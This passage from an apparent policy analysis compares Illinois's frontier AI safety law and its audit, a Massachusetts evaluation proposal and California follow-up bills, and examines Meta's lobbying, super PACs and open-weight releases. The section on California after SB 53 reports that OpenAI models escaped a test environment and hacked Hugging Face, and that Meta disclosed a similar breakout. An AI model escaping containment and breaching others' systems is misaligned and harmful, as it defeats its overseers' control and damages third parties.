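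Most of SB 315 follows SB 53. Latham & Watkins call its compute and revenue thresholds materially identical to those in California and New York, so a company covered there will almost certainly be covered in Illinois too. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws together as a de facto national standard. That weakens Meta's earlier complaint about fragmentation somewhat, though Illinois differs in requiring a yearly audit.

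### A clause on modified models in Illinois

SB 315 briefly contained almost exactly the rule that trade groups had failed to get from California. Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), which Edly-Allen filed on 19 May, excluded a model's original trainer from the term "frontier developer" "when an unaffiliated person creates a modified or derivative version of that model". It made the person who modified the model a frontier developer if they met the definition for their own version. A Senate committee endorsed the amendment 13–0 the next day.

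On 21 May Edly-Allen filed another amendment that only deleted those two sentences (Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), the second of that title). The Senate adopted both amendments that day and then passed the bill. No reason was given for the deletion, and it isn't known who asked for it.

The wording may have been the problem. Read literally, the clause would have meant that a company stopped being a frontier developer as soon as any outsider modified its model. Outsiders can modify an open-weight model within hours of its release, and the company would then have escaped its duties for the original model as well as for the modified copy. The clause's second sentence referred to duties "with respect to that modified or derivative version", which suggests that the drafters meant something narrower. They could have rewritten the clause, but the Senate's deadline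 for passing the bill was 22 May.

The enacted law therefore leaves the original developer in about the same position as SB 53 does. Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* repeats California's wording on whose fine-tuning counts towards the threshold and on incidents "pertaining to" a developer's models, so it leaves the same doubt about copies altered by someone else. A court could infer from the deletion that legislators had rejected an exemption, but the inference would be weak, because they may equally have thought the clause badly written or unnecessary.

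Whether SB 315 treats a modified copy as the original developer's model makes little difference, because the law is as light as SB 53 on misuse by others and gives victims no new right to sue. If it does, the main consequence is that the developer must file a short report within 72 hours of having good reason to believe an incident has occurred.

Jeremy Kudon of the American Innovators Network, the Andreessen Horowitz-backed group that had advertised against the RAISE Act, objected that smaller companies building on open-source models would typically fall under the bill's definition. As under SB 53, the more natural reading counts only a company's own computing. Even on the broader reading, a startup would only have to publish a short report on its model and report incidents. It would be exempt from the safety framework, the audit and the main civil penalties, which apply only above $500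 million in yearly revenue. Kudon called the audit an "expensive requirement" for startups with few lawyers or none, but only those above that threshold would have to pay for one. He also said that $500 million is no longer very much money in AI, which is a better argument for raising the threshold than for dropping the audit.

### The Illinois audit and the return of an old argument

From 2028 a large frontier developer must hire an outside auditor every year. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor sees unredacted documents, then reports on whether the developer substantially complied with the law's rules on frameworks and model reports, where it departed from them, and how good its internal controls are. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report.

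For a company that publishes weights, the audit covers what the company did before and around the release, not what others later do with the files. If the company promises in its framework to test maliciously fine-tuned versions of each model, the auditor can check whether it ran the tests. This makes such a promise more valuable to the public and riskier for the company. A minor problem for open models is that a developer must keep each audit report for as long as a model is "deployed", plus five years, but the law doesn't explain when an open-weight model stops being deployed.

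TechNet and NetChoice opposed the audit. TechNet's representative, Ninia Linero, told senators on 20 May that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards or certifications. NetChoice told a House committee on 26 May that companies cannot comply with "auditing standards that do not yet exist" (Bos 2026, *Illinois SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act Opposition Testimony*). Sherman had made almost the same complaint about safety tests two years earlier.

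The complaint is weaker here because the auditor has an easier question. Under SB 1047, a court might have had to decide whether a developer's tests were good enough. The Illinois auditor mainly checks whether a company followed the law and its own framework, and accountants already have general standards for that kind of work. Representative Daniel Didech, the House sponsor, said both small specialist firms and large accounting firms could perform the audits, according to CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill*. NetChoice was right that nobody certifies AI safety auditors and that the law creates no system for doing so, but it was wrong to claim that the bill set no standards for what audits should assess, since the text lists the contents of the auditor's report.

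Scott Wisor of Secure AI, a group that helped shape the bill, made nearly the opposite criticism. In WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026), he pointed out that a company could follow a poor framework perfectly, pass its audit and still release something dangerous. The audit is workable because it checks only whether a company follows its framework, but this also limits what it can reveal.

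In its testimony, NetChoice also attacked a ban on releasing models that posed an "unreasonable catastrophic risk" and a definition of risks to children, neither of which was in the text the Senate had passed five days before. NetChoice repeated neither complaint in its 2 June letter to Governor Pritzker, *Illinois SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act Veto Request* (Bos, 2026). It asked him to veto the bill or at least strike out the audit, and he did neither.

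Neither document mentions open-weight models or modified copies. Both have a footnote saying that NetChoice's views are not necessarily those of its members, which is another reason not to treat those views as Meta's. The documents do not show whether Meta had a view on the deleted clause, which related to its main objection to SB 1047.

### Massachusetts: evaluating the model as well as the paperwork

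The Massachusetts Senate went further on 23 July, when it passed an economic development bill with AI provisions (Massachusetts Senate, *Senate Passes Economic Development Bill Investing in Housing, Research, and Responsible AI*, 2026). The provisions combined a yearly compliance review, much like the Illinois audit, with the kind of outside judgement that Wisor wanted. The table's description of the outside judgement comes from *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown* (Ryan, 2026).

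| | Illinois audit | Massachusetts evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| How often | Every year | At least every 120 days |
| What the outsider examines | Whether the developer followed the law and its own framework | Whether its models could cause a catastrophe |
| Whose standard applies | The law's and the developer's | The evaluator's, independent of the developer's guidelines |
| Publication | Summary and redacted report | Findings made public |
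| Status | Signed; audits begin in 2028 | Passed by the Senate; in August the House and governor still had to agree |

The evaluators would look for risks of at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage. The state could not use their findings to halt development.

Anthropic supported the proposal. OpenAI opposed it, arguing that the reviews would delay cybersecurity models that could protect against the dangers legislators feared, and asked for a standard in line with the Illinois law. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* reports that Google also opposed it. No Meta position has come to light, and one can't be inferred from the rest of the industry because three of Meta's main competitors are divided.

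OpenAI's worry about delay has some basis in the figures that Chris Painter of METR gave California legislators in 2024. He said that safety testing took less than ten weeks. An evaluation that took the full ten weeks would occupy

70 ÷ 120 ≈ 58 percent

of each cycle, and there would be three cycles a year. Repeat evaluations might go faster once the evaluators knew a model, but developers also release new models often. On the other hand, a review that runs alongside a release need not hold it up, and whether it would depends on the timing rules.

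Frequent evaluation would affect open-weight models differently from closed ones. If evaluators found a danger four months after release, the developer of a closed model could fix or withdraw it, but an open-weight developer could do neither, and attackers might learn from a public finding which files to keep. Repeated evaluations would still have some value, because better tools can make an old open model more dangerous, and the findings could help the developer decide whether to publish its successor. Evaluators would learn most by testing versions with the refusals removed, but it is unclear from public accounts of the proposal whether they would have to.

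Governor Maura Healey's original economic development plan did not include the AI provisions. Under new rules, Massachusetts legislators can hold formal sessions after the end of July on bills that are with a committee of both chambers (Healy, 2026, *July 31 isn't the hard deadline anymore*). The summer deadline therefore did not by itself end the proposal.

### California after SB 53

Two other California bills concerned outside checks on AI. As introduced in 2025, SB 813 would have had private bodies certify AI developers' safety practices and given certified developers some legal protection if their models caused harm. AB 1405 would have set up a state register of AI auditors and rules on their independence, but would not have regulated how developers release models. Both bills may have changed since these early versions. For Meta, the important question about SB 813 would have been whether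 the protection covered harm done with a modified copy of a developer's model. If it did, the bill would have offered open-weight developers something Sherman did not ask for in the parts of the letter that newspapers quoted. Meta's position on either bill is not established.

In February 2026, Wiener predicted that the audit requirement left out of SB 53 could return under California's next governor, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026).

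On 21 August OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or under evaluation. In July two of its models had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, and the law had not required disclosure of the incident. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, calls this the first such request from a major laboratory. The title's "fought" is rather strong, since OpenAI had not opposed the final version of SB 53.

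SB 53 did not require a report of the incident because, like New York's final law, it generally requires one only after death, injury or a catastrophe. Illinois copied California's definition of a reportable incident, so its law would probably not have required a report either. OpenAI's amendment would require developers to monitor unreleased models for conduct that could breach another organisation's security and expose its confidential information.

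This proposal applies while the developer still holds the only copy of a model and can monitor everything it does. Its requirements are therefore the same whether or not the company later publishes the weights, and it would not revive the dispute over modified copies. Meta had a direct interest in the proposal, since Constantin reports that Meta disclosed a similar breakout days after OpenAI did. There is no known Meta response to the proposal.

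### Meta's committees for state elections

In the second half of 2025, Meta set up two super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections. One, Mobilizing Economic Transformation Across California, works only on races for state office there. The other, the American Technology Excellence Project, can operate in several states. Freeman (2026) reports in *Meta Funnels $65M Into California Super PACs to Boost Tech-Friendly Candidates* that the committees began as Meta and other companies were warning that California's legislators were advancing overly burdensome rules on AI and technology. The California committee, led by Meta's vice president of public policy, Brian Rice, planned to support candidates of either party.

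In February 2026 two more Meta committees, one for each party, began spending in Texas and Illinois. The Decoder's *Meta pours $65 million into state elections to back AI-friendly politicians*, relaying a New York Times report, describes the apparent motive as concern about a patchwork of state rules, which is the fragmentation argument from Sherman's letter. The published aims are too general to show whether Meta objected to frontier safety bills in particular or to the many other state bills on chatbots, children and data.

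The evidence does not establish that Meta's committees targeted the people who wrote or supported these bills, and some of it suggests they did not. The two best-known authors, Wiener in California and Bores in New York, were both running for Congress, whereas the committees' stated purpose was to influence races for state office. Meta did not run Leading the Future, the group that attacked Bores (Common Dreams' *Meta Drops $65 Million on Super PACs to Back Pro-AI Candidates* (2026)). *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes committees that punish legislators for promoting state AI rules, but those committees are backed by OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz.

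The Decoder reports that Meta's money in Illinois went to at least four races for the state legislature, while Common Dreams, citing the same New York Times report, calls them congressional races. The Decoder's version fits the committees' purpose better. The spending began nearly three months before SB 315 contained any text on AI, so it could not have been a response to anyone's support for that bill, though it might have been a response to a candidate's general reputation on AI. No House member voted against SB 315, so any sitting member Meta had helped to re-elect either voted for it or did not vote.

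Election spending can also influence legislators who were never targeted, since a member considering an AI bill may think about where the money will go next time. Chenoweth (2026), in *AI super PACs flood money into state elections*, reports committees on both sides of the AI debate, so the pressure came from both. The unanimous House vote suggests that in Illinois this pressure was not enough to stop a transparency law.

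### Meta's open and closed models in 2026

Sherman predicted in 2024 that developers would stop publishing their models' weights if they feared liability for what others did with them. SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, so 2026 is the first year in which anyone could compare that prediction with how companies behave under a lasting state law on frontier models.

Meta has released both closed and open models since the laws took effect. On 8 April it released Muse Spark, the successor to its Llama 4 models, and kept the weights private. On 10 August it released Muse Glimmer with open weights, so it evidently did not think California's new law made open release intolerable. But Meta had built its reputation in AI on open models, and its first major model of the year was closed.

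Meta has mostly cited safety in its public explanations. In *Personal Superintelligence*, an open letter published in July 2025, Mark Zuckerberg wrote that the company would have to be careful about what it open sourced, because more capable systems would raise new safety concerns. Zuckerberg did not mention state law in the letter, which came out two months before Newsom signed SB 53. In September 2026, Zuckerberg said that Meta had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to the Indian news outlet ETV Bharat.

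When Meta released the open model Muse Glimmer, Zuckerberg urged the United States to lower its barriers to open models, according to the Hindustan Times. He may have had state laws in mind, among other barriers, but his appeal was general and did not claim that a particular law had made Meta hold back an open model. The available evidence does not establish that state law played any part in Meta's decision to keep Muse Spark closed.

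Muse Glimmer does not show that Sherman was wrong, nor Muse Spark that he was right, mainly because the bill he was writing about never took effect, and SB 53 has no comparable rule on modified copies. If Meta had published every model it trained in 2026, that would have shown that a company can tolerate a disclosure law, which Meta's mild welcome for SB 53 had already suggested.

If Meta trained Muse Glimmer with less compute than SB 53's threshold, it had no duties under the law for that release, and publishing the model is not evidence of how the company weighs those duties. The name suggests a smaller companion to Muse Spark, but it doesn't establish how much compute Meta used for training.

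Companies also have several reasons to close a model that are unrelated to legislation. They can sell access to it, keep their methods from competitors and control how people use it. These reasons grow stronger as models become more expensive and more capable. Meta could therefore have moved towards closed models in 2026 even if every state bill had failed, and a closed flagship with an open companion is little evidence either way about the law's effect.

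Other developers could provide a comparison, but OpenAI published gpt-oss, the obvious American example, in August 2025, nearly two months before SB 53 became law. It is not yet clear whether other American developers kept publishing weights at the same rate after January 2026. A useful count would include only models above the compute threshold and would separate developers with more than $500 million in revenue from the rest. If the law discouraged open releases, they should fall more among the large companies, which have heavier duties under it, than among the small ones. The count would still be small, because few companies train models of that size and fewer publish the weights.
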